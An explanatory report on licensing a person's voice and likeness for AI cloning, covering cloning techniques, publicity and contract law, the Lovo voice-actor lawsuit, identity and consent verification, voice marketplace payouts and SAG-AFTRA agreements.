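# Licensing a person's voice and likeness to AI: can machine-readable consent set the limits?

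## What a licence to use someone's likeness must do

In a likeness licence, a person permits someone else to reproduce their recognisable features, such as their face, voice, name or way of moving. Performers have sold such permissions for decades. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), a US federal appeals court coined the term "right of publicity" in 1953, in a case about who could publish a man's photograph. In the 2020s, companies that make digital replicas, meaning AI-generated media that recognisably show or sound like a real person, began buying these permissions too. The rapper Snoop Dogg has lent his voice to an AI app.

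Alongside the contracts, engineers have begun to design machine-readable consent, which records permissions in a fixed format that software can find and interpret. Some permissions are attached to the media file. Others are stored in a consent registry, a database that an AI system can query before it acts. It is still unclear whether such permissions can limit what AI systems produce.

### How AI copies a voice or a face

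During training, a speech model learns from many speakers how written words become sound and how voices differ. Alibaba's Qwen team used more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages for this stage, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Using the finished model to produce speech is called inference. A voice clone is a model, or a setting of a model, that speaks new text in a particular person's voice. Developers make clones in two ways.

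The quick way to clone a voice leaves the model unchanged. The user supplies a short recording, which the software uses to steer the model during inference. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes one design, for a model that generates video with sound. The system places an encoded version of the recording before the speech it generates, so that the new speech continues from the recording. It also computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole voice, and uses it to adjust the output throughout. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, asks for about a minute of audio for this kind of clone and describes the result as an "educated guess" that draws on what the model learned from its earlier training data. This method may work less well for unusual voices. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice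 Cloning* (2026) treats as an open question whether quick cloning keeps the distinctive features of dysarthria, a speech impairment with neurological causes.

The slower way is to continue training the model on recordings of one person until the model itself has changed. ElevenLabs recommends between 30 minutes and three hours of audio for this, and says in *What is the difference between Instant Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?* that training usually takes three to six hours. Either way, ElevenLabs explains, the clone holds a representation of the voice, not a recording, so it can speak sentences the person never spoke.

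Copying a face can take even less material. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Yan Ren (2026) gave ChatGPT one photograph of Ren's own face and asked for a new portrait that preserved the person's identity. On default settings, ChatGPT returned a recognisable likeness.

By July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that rapid copying took minimal expertise. Copying has become easier since. Qwen3-TTS clones a voice from three seconds of audio, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. Fish Audio published the parameters of a larger speech model that made fewer voice-cloning errors than every system compared with it in five languages, including English and German (*Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, 2026). Anyone can run or alter these open-weight models without the developer, so a check on the developer's website does not affect people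 who have downloaded a copy. Cloning has also become easy to add to other products. The video generator described above needed one extra layer and a fairly short round of further training. Its largest version then matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did, across 674 pairings of speaker and text.

When a voice actor had to record each job herself, she could prevent a use by declining the job, and the client had to ask again for the next one. Others can use a clone of her voice without her, including people she has never met. A co-founder of Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs, told customers that they could "make that voice say anything that you want". She therefore has to set standing rules in advance for requests she will never see.

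### Four kinds of right in one voice

Lovo is also the defendant in a lawsuit that separates several legal categories people often confuse. The legal commentary *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025; ROP stands for right of publicity) describes the allegations of two voice actors, Lehrman and Sage. They say Lovo hired them through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings that an employee said were for "research purposes only" and Sage $400 for what a manager described as internal test scripts. They say they later found clones of their voices on sale to Lovo's subscribers under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, a stage at which the court assumes that the allegations are true. He let the contract and publicity claims go ahead and dismissed several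 others, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reported.

**Copyright** covers a recording but not the voice in it. Sage could sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in a pitch to investors, but neither actor could sue in copyright over the clones' new speech, because copyright in a sound recording protects only against duplication of the recorded sounds themselves. The judge also dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training is, but he allowed them to try again. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise holds that replicating someone's voice or image does not by itself infringe copyright.

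The **right of publicity**, which exists in many US states, lets people control commercial use of their name, image or voice. The actors did better with this claim. Lovo could not escape it by giving the clones invented names, and the judge noted that Lovo's subscribers might be liable too. However, the Copyright Office found that some states have no such right and that many of the others cover only commercial uses.

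**A contract** can be far more detailed than either, naming the book, the language and the month. The judge let the contract claim proceed based on the chat messages and Fiverr's terms of service. But a contract binds only those who made it, and a subscriber who picked "Kyle Snow" from a menu had promised Lehrman nothing. Contracts can also give away too much. The Copyright Office describes agreements that hand over a performer's identity exclusively and permanently, and recommends a federal law that would let people license their replica rights but not transfer them outright.

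**Data protection rights** apply earlier than the rest, when someone collects or analyses information about a person, whether or not they go on to make a replica. Biometric data, measurements of the body or voice that can identify someone, often get special protection. A speaker embedding can be such a measurement, so even a company that only wants to confirm that the right person is consenting may need permission to make the comparison. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, asks for that consent separately and never stores the embeddings.

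Musicians are now testing how far these rights reach without copyright. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that 20 named plaintiffs are suing Suno, an AI music generator, under publicity laws and an Illinois statute on biometric privacy. Suno says it built its current model only from licensed music. The plaintiffs answer that a record label's licence for a recording cannot include the artist's identity because the label does not own it. Suno also says it converts artists' names in prompts into general musical descriptions. The judge denied Suno's earlier motion to dismiss because the plaintiffs had since filed a new complaint, so the argument is still undecided.

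### An example: one voice, one year, two prohibitions

An invented case makes the terms concrete. Lucía Ferrer, a voice actor, agrees that an audiobook publisher may clone her voice on these conditions:

- The publisher may use the clone to narrate audiobooks in Spanish, from 1 January to 31 December 2027, for a fee per finished hour.
- Nobody may use the clone in advertising.
- Nobody may use her recordings, or the clone's speech, to train any other model.

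The wording already needs care. If the publisher orders the slower kind of clone, Ferrer must allow the training of one model and forbid the rest. With a quick clone, she need not allow any training. Her terms must cover the clone's speech as well as her recordings. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a developer can train later models on an earlier model's output, after which the original material no longer matters. Somebody must also decide whether a thirty-second extract in an online bookshop is part of the audiobook or an advertisement for it.

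Real lawsuits have raised the issue behind Ferrer's ban on training. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) covers cases in which book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. Both companies have asked the courts to dismiss the cases. Lawyers who draft music deals separate permissions as Ferrer does. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), a law firm's note, distinguishes permission to train a model, permission to use its output, and permission for users to request a recognisable voice. Ferrer's licence permits a narrow range of output and bars further training, but it does not specify who may type the text. A careful publisher would want that written down, because letting its editors prompt the clone is different from letting its listeners do so.

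### Six steps from consent to remedy

Ferrer's conditions can take effect only if six things happen in order. Together, these should establish authorisation, meaning a valid permission from the person concerned for a particular use at a particular time. The last column of the table shows where Ren's five proposed controls for licensed likeness fit.

| Step | What it requires | In Ferrer's case | Ren's control |
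|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | Show that the person who consents is the person whom the system will copy | The voice on the recordings is hers, and so is the signature | None |
| Agree scope | Fix the purposes, users, media, places, period and price | Spanish audiobooks in 2027, paid by the hour | Scope, settlement |
| Encode the permission | Write the terms in a format that software can interpret | Audiobooks: yes. Advertising: no. Training: no | Scope |
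| Attach or publish it | Put the record in the file or in a registry | Each chapter carries the terms or points to them | Provenance, attribution |
| Check before use | Compare every request with the record before generating | The software refuses to voice a car commercial | Scope, revocation |
| End or enforce it | Stop at expiry or withdrawal, reconcile payments, pursue breaches | No new narration after 31 December 2027 | Revocation, settlement |

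Ren gives each control a typical failure and a test. Scope fails when somebody treats permission for one use as permission for another, and the test is whether the system blocks a request outside the terms. Provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a file, fails when somebody takes that history as proof of permission, an error close to one that Ren saw several AI systems make. The test adds a provenance record, leaves the permission unchanged and checks whether the decision changes. Attribution means that later users can still learn that AI made the work and who holds the rights. Settlement means that an auditor can match the record of use with the price and the payment. For Ren, revocation means withdrawing or narrowing a permission, and a system passes if it blocks requests that arrive afterwards.

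This is a good list for checking a system that already has a genuine permission on file. It leaves out proof of identity, which Ren treats as a separate question. That gap matters because a scheme that perfectly enforces an impostor's consent is worse than no scheme. Ren calls the framework a design hypothesis, and the accompanying experiment did not test attribution or settlement. Ren is also involved in a commercial project on licensed AI use of artists' likenesses.

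### Could other permissions over AI work the same way?

Most of the other permissions people give AI companies and AI systems, over their documents, messages and browsing, amount to a single "I agree". A likeness licence looks like a better pattern. It is easy to say whose permission counts, because Ferrer's voice has only one bearer, whereas Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI note that a music track may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and musicians whose work it samples. The uses of a voice are also easy to separate, and the market priced them separately before cloning arrived. On Fiverr, the basic purchase of a voice recording excluded commercials, and a buyer who wanted them paid for a higher tier. The way a licence is priced matters too, since a publisher that pays by the hour has to count the hours.

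Each of these advantages has limits. Voices are less exclusive than fingerprints, and the judge in the Lovo case worried that broad trademark rights in a voice would threaten a newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman or Sage. A voice that starts with one owner may later have other claimants. Shi and DiFranzo, in *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a study of AI replicas of the dead, argue that consent records an initial relation between a person and a proposed use, and cannot by itself cover later changes to the model or its transfer to someone else. Pistilli and Trevelin, in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), add that people usually learn what data a company collects about them but not what it later generates from that data. Ferrer can agree to a category of books, but she cannot read in advance every sentence her clone will speak.

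The likeness licence would have to meet several difficult requirements to serve as a general pattern. Software run by people who never signed the licence would have to find its terms and obey them, but the record on this is poor. Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that web crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, comply less as site owners' instructions become stricter. Withdrawing consent would have to affect models already trained on the material. The licence would also have to be opt-in, meaning that a use is barred until the person allows it. Under opt-out, a use goes ahead until the person objects, so people have to track down systems they have never heard of. Finally, the licence would have to protect people who have no fee to negotiate, because nobody bargains individually with everyone whose name appears in a company's files.

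## Proving that the person who consents is the person being copied

Before a company clones Lucía Ferrer's voice, it needs to know that the voice on the recordings belongs to the person making the request. Her publisher also needs to know that this person is the Lucía Ferrer who signed the contract. Audio software can check whether two voices match, but establishing a legal name usually takes a passport or similar document. Voice companies have put most of their effort into comparing voices, and some have skipped even that.

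### Enrolling a voice, step by step

ElevenLabs keeps its strictest check, Voice Captcha, for "professional" clones, the kind that need further training on at least half an hour of speech. The original description, in ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice and Speak the Languages*, sets out this sequence:

1. The customer uploads recordings of a single speaker.
2. ElevenLabs displays a short text, and the customer has ten seconds to read it aloud.
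3. Software compares the voice in the reading with the voice in the uploads.
4. If the two match, training goes ahead. If not, the customer has four more attempts, and then has to ask staff to verify the voice by hand.

The unfamiliar text protects against old recordings. Someone who owns all of Ferrer's audiobooks has hours of her voice, but no recording of her reading a passage that ElevenLabs has only just shown. This is a simple liveness check, a test that a real person is taking part now. Face checks use a live selfie for the same purpose.

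Genuine speakers can fail the voice check, and the tips in ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* suggest why. They recommend using equipment like that used for the samples, speaking in a similar style, avoiding background noise and reading each line only once. A narrator who uploads studio recordings and then reads the prompt into a laptop in her kitchen may not sound enough like her samples. Anyone who uses up all the attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask support for help.

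Some people cannot take the test. The prompt is an image, so a visually impaired speaker may need manual verification, as ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning quickstart* acknowledges. The files that staff ask for vary from case to case. Staff also review clones that customers want to offer to the public. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*, the library accepts only professional clones "verified by a human".

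Instant clones get a much lighter check. In ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* guide, the customer uploads the audio, names the clone and confirms having the right and the consent to make it, but nobody has to read anything aloud. An ElevenLabs technical explainer contradicts this by describing a voice check for both kinds of clone, while the company's product comparison lists only "consent confirmation" for the instant kind. If the step-by-step guide is right, the strength of the check depends on the quality of the clone rather than the danger to the speaker. An impostor making a phone call does not need audiobook quality, and a minute of someone's speech is far easier to find than half an hour.

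A voice check also doesn't show what the speaker has agreed to, since reading out an arbitrary text is not consent to anything. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", which unlocks cloning only after the speaker has said aloud that they consent. The wording of that sentence would matter. Lehrman and Sage, the actors suing Lovo, say they made their recordings willingly, so their voices would have passed any comparison. They might have refused to record a sentence that named the commercial use.

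### How software decides that two voices match

ElevenLabs says only that it compares "voice profiles". The usual technique starts from speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that summarise a voice. Developers train the embedding model so that two recordings of one person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then calculates a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

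score(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so the highest possible score is 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If Ferrer's samples give (3, 4) and her reading gives (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If a stranger's reading gives (5, 0), the score is 15 / 25 = 0.6. Face comparison works the same way, with embeddings that a model computes from photographs.

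Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Suppose a company tests its software on ten genuine speakers and ten impostors who use their own voices, and gets these invented scores:

- **Genuine speakers:** 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.83, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93
- **Impostors:** 0.12, 0.19, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.57, 0.63, 0.73

| Threshold | Genuine speakers rejected | Impostors accepted |
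|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold in the table brings both error rates to zero. Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, the value at which the two rates match, which is 10% in this example. A business may well prefer a different threshold. If 1,000 honest customers and 20 impostors apply, a threshold of 0.75 rejects all the impostors but also 400 customers. A threshold of 0.55 accepts every customer, along with six impostors. The company loses money on each customer it rejects, while the harm from a false acceptance falls mostly on someone who has never heard of the company.

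Allowing retries can help an impostor pass. If an impostor had a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Real attempts are not independent, since a voice very unlike the target's will stay that way, but a person who sounds fairly like the target does gain from each extra try.

A clone is harder to reject than a human impostor because it is built to resemble the target. Suppose a clone of Ferrer scores 0.88 in the example above. Any threshold high enough to stop it would also reject eight of the ten genuine speakers. Developers usually measure a clone's resemblance by comparing embeddings, much as a speaker check does, and clones keep improving by such measures. These scores do not directly predict how often clones would pass a given product's check, because each company picks its own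 embedding model and threshold, and ElevenLabs' description of Voice Captcha includes neither a threshold nor an error rate. Still, because better cloning raises similarity, a company also needs a separate detector for synthetic speech. Detectors often struggled to tell real voices from synthetic ones when NBC Miami covered the subject in 2025.

### What happened when Consumer Reports tried to clone a colleague

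In March 2025 the US nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each, using existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four only required the researchers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

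The other two products had stronger safeguards. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami called difficult to falsify except with a clone from another service. NBC Miami counted Resemble AI among five products whose safeguards were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports left it out of its count of four products with no real barrier.

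Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study had a small sample, relied partly on companies' own reports and did not get answers from all of them. One successful clone is still enough to show that a tick box does not stop an impostor, but measuring how often a real check such as Descript's fails would take many attempts with many voices.

Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me* reported that ElevenLabs replied with a list of safeguards: customer screening, Voice Captcha, and "No-Go Voice", which blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The reply does not contradict the finding, since Voice Captcha protects the professional route and No-Go Voice does not help an ordinary employee.

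Speechify, one of the six products, has since been tested again. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, with students from UCLA's law school, addressed a complaint about it to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a sign-up that required only an email address, followed by a tick box. Speechify had added a script for the speaker to read, but according to the complaint the software did not check that the speaker had read it, and customers could upload a file instead. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure who had given no licence. The complaint is an advocacy document, but its account of the tick box agrees with the earlier test.

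By October 2026, Speechify's service for software developers had much stricter consent checks than another Speechify product, in which testers had found almost no check a few months earlier. Under the new process, described in *Voice cloning consent*, Speechify issues a phrase that works only once. The speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words against the phrase, matches the voice with the sample and keeps the recording as evidence. An older process, which accepted a name and an email address as proof of consent, was still running for some customers, and Speechify had not yet announced when it would end. The technique was evidently available, but one careful provider protects Ferrer very little if an impostor can go to a careless one.

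### From a voice to a named person

Matching two recordings does not establish the speaker's name. ElevenLabs does not ordinarily ask for an identity document when it makes a professional clone, so a successful match shows only that the account holder's voice fits the samples. To contract with Ferrer, the publisher also needs evidence that the account holder is Ferrer.

The common solution is to match an identity document with a selfie. HumanSignal, which makes data-labelling software, asks some contractors for a government ID and a live selfie. The check takes two to five minutes and compares the name they typed with the name on the ID, and the photograph on the ID with the selfie. The MLC's *Completing Your Identity Verification* describes a similar requirement for new members of the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes music royalties in the United States. Such a check connects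 a name to a face but not to a voice. If the applicant reads a prompt aloud on camera, one recording can connect all three. OpenAI's video app Sora used a short video with sound to enrol people's likenesses.

The Human Consent Registry, where people declare what AI may do with their identity, has to confirm the identity of anyone who signs up. RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, opened it in June 2026 and has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. The foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* lists "Verify your identity" as the first step but doesn't describe the method. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, the sign-up form asks for a name, a profession and something that identifies the person, such as a website or social media account. The person then receives a Human Consent ID.

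A long-standing public account is decent evidence of identity for a film star but weak evidence for a retired teacher with no website, because a stranger can open an account in her name within minutes. The registry may run more checks than the form suggests, but an AI company that finds a permission there needs to know how strong the proof of identity behind it is. The US standards agency NIST grades identity checks by assurance level and requires providers to document each step. A consent registry could publish the level alongside each permission.

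### Namesakes, sound-alikes, children and agents

A better comparison would not solve the problem of two people sharing a name. Suppose a second Lucía Ferrer, a dentist, registers honestly and allows every use of her identity. Software that searches by name then finds two genuine records with opposite permissions. The profession and website help a human reader tell them apart, but someone making a clone may have only an audio file with neither attached.

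Sound-alikes are a harder problem, because everyone may be telling the truth. A woman who naturally sounds like Ferrer can pass Voice Captcha with her own voice, and the clone will sound like Ferrer. A system that blocked every voice close to a protected one would prevent this, but it would also bar the other woman from licensing her own voice. Lookalikes raise the same problem for faces. They also weaken the document check, since an identical twin might pass a selfie comparison with the other twin's passport.

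When the person being copied is a child, the system needs proof of who the child is, who the parent is and how they are related. A parent's passport doesn't show who their children are. Biometric Update's *Parental consent in focus at day 3* reported that the Dutch government has experimented with digital proof of such relationships, so that a verified guardian could approve a child's use of an app. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Parental Consent* covers standards for binding identities and logging consent. Both deal with access to online services. A likeness licence is more complicated because a child's voice changes, and the child may grow up not to want what the parent allowed.

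The registry and ElevenLabs treat agents differently. The registry takes direct entries from people without representation and offers an "approved pathway" to those with an agent, guild or manager, according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*. This suits performers who employ someone to handle such matters, but the registry must then check the agent's identity, the agent's authority and whether that authority still holds after a quarrel. ElevenLabs avoids the problem by not letting anyone make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with consent. Ferrer would have to create the clone in her own account and send her publisher a private link. This is slower, but it leaves her in control of the account and is probably better for a working narrator.

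### The privacy cost of proving who you are

Stronger proof usually means collecting more data. Someone who fears misuse of her face must first send a company an image of it, and often her passport too. The identity-checking firm Onfido's consent notice, *Consent to process biometric data and sensitive data*, lets the firm use such data to improve its own services where the law permits. Anyone who refuses has to ask the company that ordered the check for another way to verify their identity. The privacy objection is strongest for people who register only to refuse copying, since they could have kept this data to themselves by not registering.

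The privacy objection is weaker for voice cloning itself, because Ferrer has already uploaded at least half an hour of speech and a ten-second reading adds almost nothing. The passport is more sensitive, and a company need not keep it. *On KYC checks and Persona* (Gardner, 2026) describes how a nonprofit that handles money for open-source projects checked some users once and stored only "pass" or "fail". But a "pass" is of little use if somebody later claims that the voice at enrolment belonged to an impostor. A sensible compromise would be to delete the document and keep the consent recording, as Speechify does, because a court or an auditor would want that recording as evidence.

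Other designs reduce the number of organisations that see the document. Persona (2026) says its Relay service gives the organisation that requested a check only the result, and keeps the person's identity separate from what they are doing online. This is the vendor's own description, and the person must still trust whoever inspects the ID. *Proof’s VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports on a credential that people obtain once and reuse at participating organisations. *DIACC targets biometric binding, connected registries to close cross-sector ID gap* (Burt, 2026) reports that DIACC, Canada's digital identity council, argues that such credentials and linked registries could cut repeated checks. For a voice licence, the credential can establish that the applicant is Lucía Ferrer, but the cloning company still has to compare her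 voice with the samples.

A registry could also ask for less proof for a refusal than for a permission, because a false permission can put someone's voice on sale, while a false refusal usually blocks uses the person never wanted. Ferrer is an exception because she earns her living from licences. If a rival or a former manager registered a refusal in her name, she could lose a year's work, so a registry that checks refusals lightly still needs to let the real person overturn them quickly.

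## Voice marketplaces and performers' contracts

Once Lucía Ferrer has proved that a voice is hers, she can license it in two ways. She can list a clone on a marketplace, where strangers use it on standard terms, or she can negotiate a contract with one client. The marketplace reaches far more customers, but a contract gives her more say over how her voice is used.

### How the Voice Library sells a permission

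ElevenLabs' Voice Library is a catalogue of voices that includes clones people have made of themselves. Staff check each of these clones against rules on names, child safety, hate speech and references to celebrities. Customers can then search by language, accent or age. According to ElevenLabs (2026), they can also upload an audio file to find similar voices. This could hurt Ferrer even if she never joins, because a client who can't get a licence from her could upload one of her audiobooks and pick the nearest match.

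Owners who do join give one broad permission. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), which every owner accepts, free and paying customers may generate speech with a shared voice. Each voice comes with a licence for commercial use. ElevenLabs may rename or remove a voice without telling its owner. Owners give up any claim to royalties beyond the platform's payments. Illinois residents cannot take part. Musicians suing Suno invoke that state's biometric privacy law.

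Owners can switch on "live moderation", software that checks customers' text and tries to block prohibited categories. ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it will work, and switching it on later does not affect customers who already have the voice. Neither the Addendum nor ElevenLabs' help page, *What is Live Moderation?*, lists the categories. WellSaid, a competitor, publishes a list that includes sexually explicit material, hate speech and extreme obscenity, the last because its voice actors dislike it.

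Filters like these would not enforce Ferrer's ban on advertising, since a script for a car commercial is rarely obscene or hateful. ElevenLabs says in its post about the marketplace that owners can choose the use cases for their voices. But the Addendum describes no such setting, and in the same post the company praises the marketplace for supplying radio commercials. Ferrer would be wise to assume that sharing her voice there means allowing advertisements. ACE Studio asks for even more. Under its *Voice Library Addendum*, owners let anyone use their voices for any commercial purpose and earn nothing.

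### What a shared voice earns

Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2024), voice owners could choose their own rate, up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters of text, and free users could not use a voice priced this way. ElevenLabs has since closed that option to newly shared voices, as it explains in *What are custom rates and credit multipliers?*. It now sets a default rate for these voices, which depends partly on customers' subscription plans and partly on the notice period, the time for which existing users keep a voice after its owner removes it. Owners who want a higher rate have to accept a longer notice period.

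In a 2025 guide, ElevenLabs put the default rate at about $0.03 per 1,000 characters. At that rate, a voice owner would earn:

- **From a ten-minute video script** of 9,000 characters: 9 × $0.03 = $0.27.
- **From a 70,000-word novel**, at six characters a word including spaces: 420 × $0.03 = $12.60.
- **$1,000 in a month** only if customers generated 33.3 million characters, or about 79 such novels.

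ElevenLabs pays out only once the balance passes a threshold, which is $10 in most countries according to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*. Thirty-seven of those video scripts would earn $9.99, just under that threshold. Use by free customers earns nothing.

The guide equates 1,000 characters with about 90 seconds of speech, so the rate is roughly $1.20 per finished hour. For conversations with AI phone and chat agents, the current terms cap the owner's share at $0.01 a minute, or $0.60 an hour. Kits AI's *Monitoring your earnings* gives a rate of $0.20 a minute, about ten times the ElevenLabs figure for narration, but Kits AI pays only for audio that customers download.

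These sums are tiny compared with a narrator's usual fee, but some of the work would not otherwise have been done. Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer profiled by ElevenLabs, says that conventional production would have cost more than $3,000 for each of his daughter's novels, which the family could not afford. He used synthetic voices instead, and now earns a full-time living from his own clone. The harder case is a publisher that could have paid Ferrer for ten hours of narration but decides to spend under $100 on credits.

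By May 2026, ElevenLabs had paid voice owners over $22 million, up from $11 million six months earlier, and more than 10,400 people were earning. If all of them had earned throughout those six months, the average would be about $176 a month each. ElevenLabs gives no median, and a few popular voices probably take much of the total. The company's examples are all successes, such as the voice actor Jessica Anne Bogart, who has made more from the marketplace than from the previous five years of her acting career.

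Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*, profiles Victoria Lynn Carroll, who makes over $4,500 a month from two clones of her voice, each of which took about a day to record. She earns a commission whenever someone uses an AI app that answers in her voice. Carroll has ten years of professional experience and says this income replaces work she lost to AI.

### Approving one project at a time

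On ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace, which opened in November 2025, customers must request a celebrity's voice rather than simply select it. According to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, the customer describes the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use, and the performer or rights holder accepts or refuses. If they accept, the two sides sign a licence that should set the uses, territories and period. A complex request can take several weeks or longer. No one generates any audio until both sides have signed, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*.

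Michael Caine, who joined at the launch, can therefore reject a project before anyone hears his voice in it. A voice owner in the Voice Library gets usage figures only after the voice has been used. The same company runs both services, so the technology is unlikely to explain the difference. Somebody has to read each request, which is worthwhile for a celebrity's fee but not for 27 cents. ElevenLabs has also offered an option in between. *Turn your voice into passive income* advertised negotiated deals of 1 to 11 years, with an up-front fee, for voices that every customer would see in the default list.

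Ferrer's terms show what she would lose by using the standard interface:

| Ferrer's condition | Voice Library | Negotiated licence |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish audiobooks only | No setting in the Addendum | Can name the publisher, language and titles |
| No advertising | Text filter only; customers get commercial rights | Can forbid it and set a penalty |
| No training on the clone's speech | No setting in the Addendum | Can forbid it, though breaches are hard to detect |
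| Ends on 31 December 2027 | She must remove the voice, and the notice period then runs | Ends on the agreed date |
| Fee per finished hour | ElevenLabs sets a rate per character | Whatever the two sides agree |

A contract can include any condition that both sides can put into words, but it does not stop the software from carrying out a request that breaks one. If an editor at the publisher pastes in a car commercial, the software will voice it, and Ferrer can only complain later. Her best arrangement is probably to share the clone with the publisher through a private link, which limits who can use the voice, and to sign a contract that covers what they may use it for.

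### What the actors' union has negotiated

Few performers have Michael Caine's bargaining power, but SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen and voice performers, bargains for its members as a group. AI was an issue in its 118-day strike in 2023 and in a later video game strike that lasted about a year.

The film and television contract that ended the 2023 strike required producers to give a reasonably specific description of how they intended to use a digital replica. The performer had to consent in a separate document or in a contract clause that she signed or initialled separately. When a replica stood in for a performer in the production that had hired her, the producer had to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. This pay rule matters as much as the consent rule because it removes much of the saving from replacing her.

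The video game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025, requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that clause, a studio could keep making dialogue with strikers' replicas. A single voice owner who removes her clone from a marketplace has no such leverage, because customers can choose another voice.

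The union has also signed agreements with AI voice companies. Under its 2024 agreement with Narrativ, which connects performers with advertisers, performers set their own price at or above the union minimum for audio commercials, and advertisers need the performer's consent for each advertisement. So an online marketplace can offer a minimum price and approval of each use if someone with enough bargaining power insists on them.

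The main weakness of these protections is their limited coverage. Accarrino points out in *ElevenLabs Launches AI Voice Licensing Marketplace* that they apply only to union work, which leaves out most of the commercial market. Lovo had approached Lehrman and Sage through a freelance website.

### What happened to Lehrman and Sage's conditions

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage asked what their recordings were for. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss, sets out the messages that the actors say they exchanged with anonymous buyers. Lehrman asked his buyer to guarantee that the scripts would be used only for the buyer's research project. The buyer did so and confirmed that nobody would rearrange the recordings. Sage asked whether her recordings would go on air. Her buyer, who the actors say was a Lovo co-founder, replied that the scripts were for internal use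 and "will not require rights of any sort".

In 2019 and 2020 performers mostly worried that a client would broadcast a test recording or cut it into something new, and cloning does not come up in the exchanges the judge recounts. Lehrman's question still covered cloning because he allowed one use and ruled out everything else, whereas a list of forbidden uses would probably have missed it.

The actors discovered the clones by accident, when they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice narrating part of a podcast. The podcast's makers subscribed to Lovo, which promised paying customers full commercial rights, including for advertising. The actors believe Lehrman's clone was the software's default voice and estimate that customers may have used it in thousands of projects. When their lawyers wrote to Lovo in 2023, the company replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible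 and that it had removed both voices. The actors say the voices stayed available.

Lovo argued that no valid contract existed. New York law requires a signed written record for agreements that the parties cannot complete within a year, and a promise never to use a recording for anything else has no end date. Judge Oetken agreed that the rule applied but held that Lovo had not shown that the chat messages failed to meet it. The messages recorded what Lovo was buying, the price and the restrictions, and a screen name could count as a signature if the person using it meant to be bound. The ruling is encouraging for freelancers, whose only contract is often a chat thread.

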